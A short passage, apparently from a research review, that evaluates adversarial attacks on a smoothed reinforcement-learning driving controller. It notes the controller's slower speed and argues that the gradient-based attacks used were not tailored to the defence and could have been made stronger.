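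Without an attack, this controller averaged 11.0 metres per second, 14% slower than the undefended SAC controller, so its lower speed may account for some of its safety.

The attackers in both studies were time-adaptive and used the defended controller's own gradients, so these tests were much stronger than tests with random noise or FGSM. But neither attack was tailored to the smoothing constraint. Both searched for each perturbation in 50 steps of one fiftieth of the budget, starting from the true observation. The first tests of adversary-agnostic distillation had the same weakness. Larger steps and several random starts would have improved the attacks with little extra computation.
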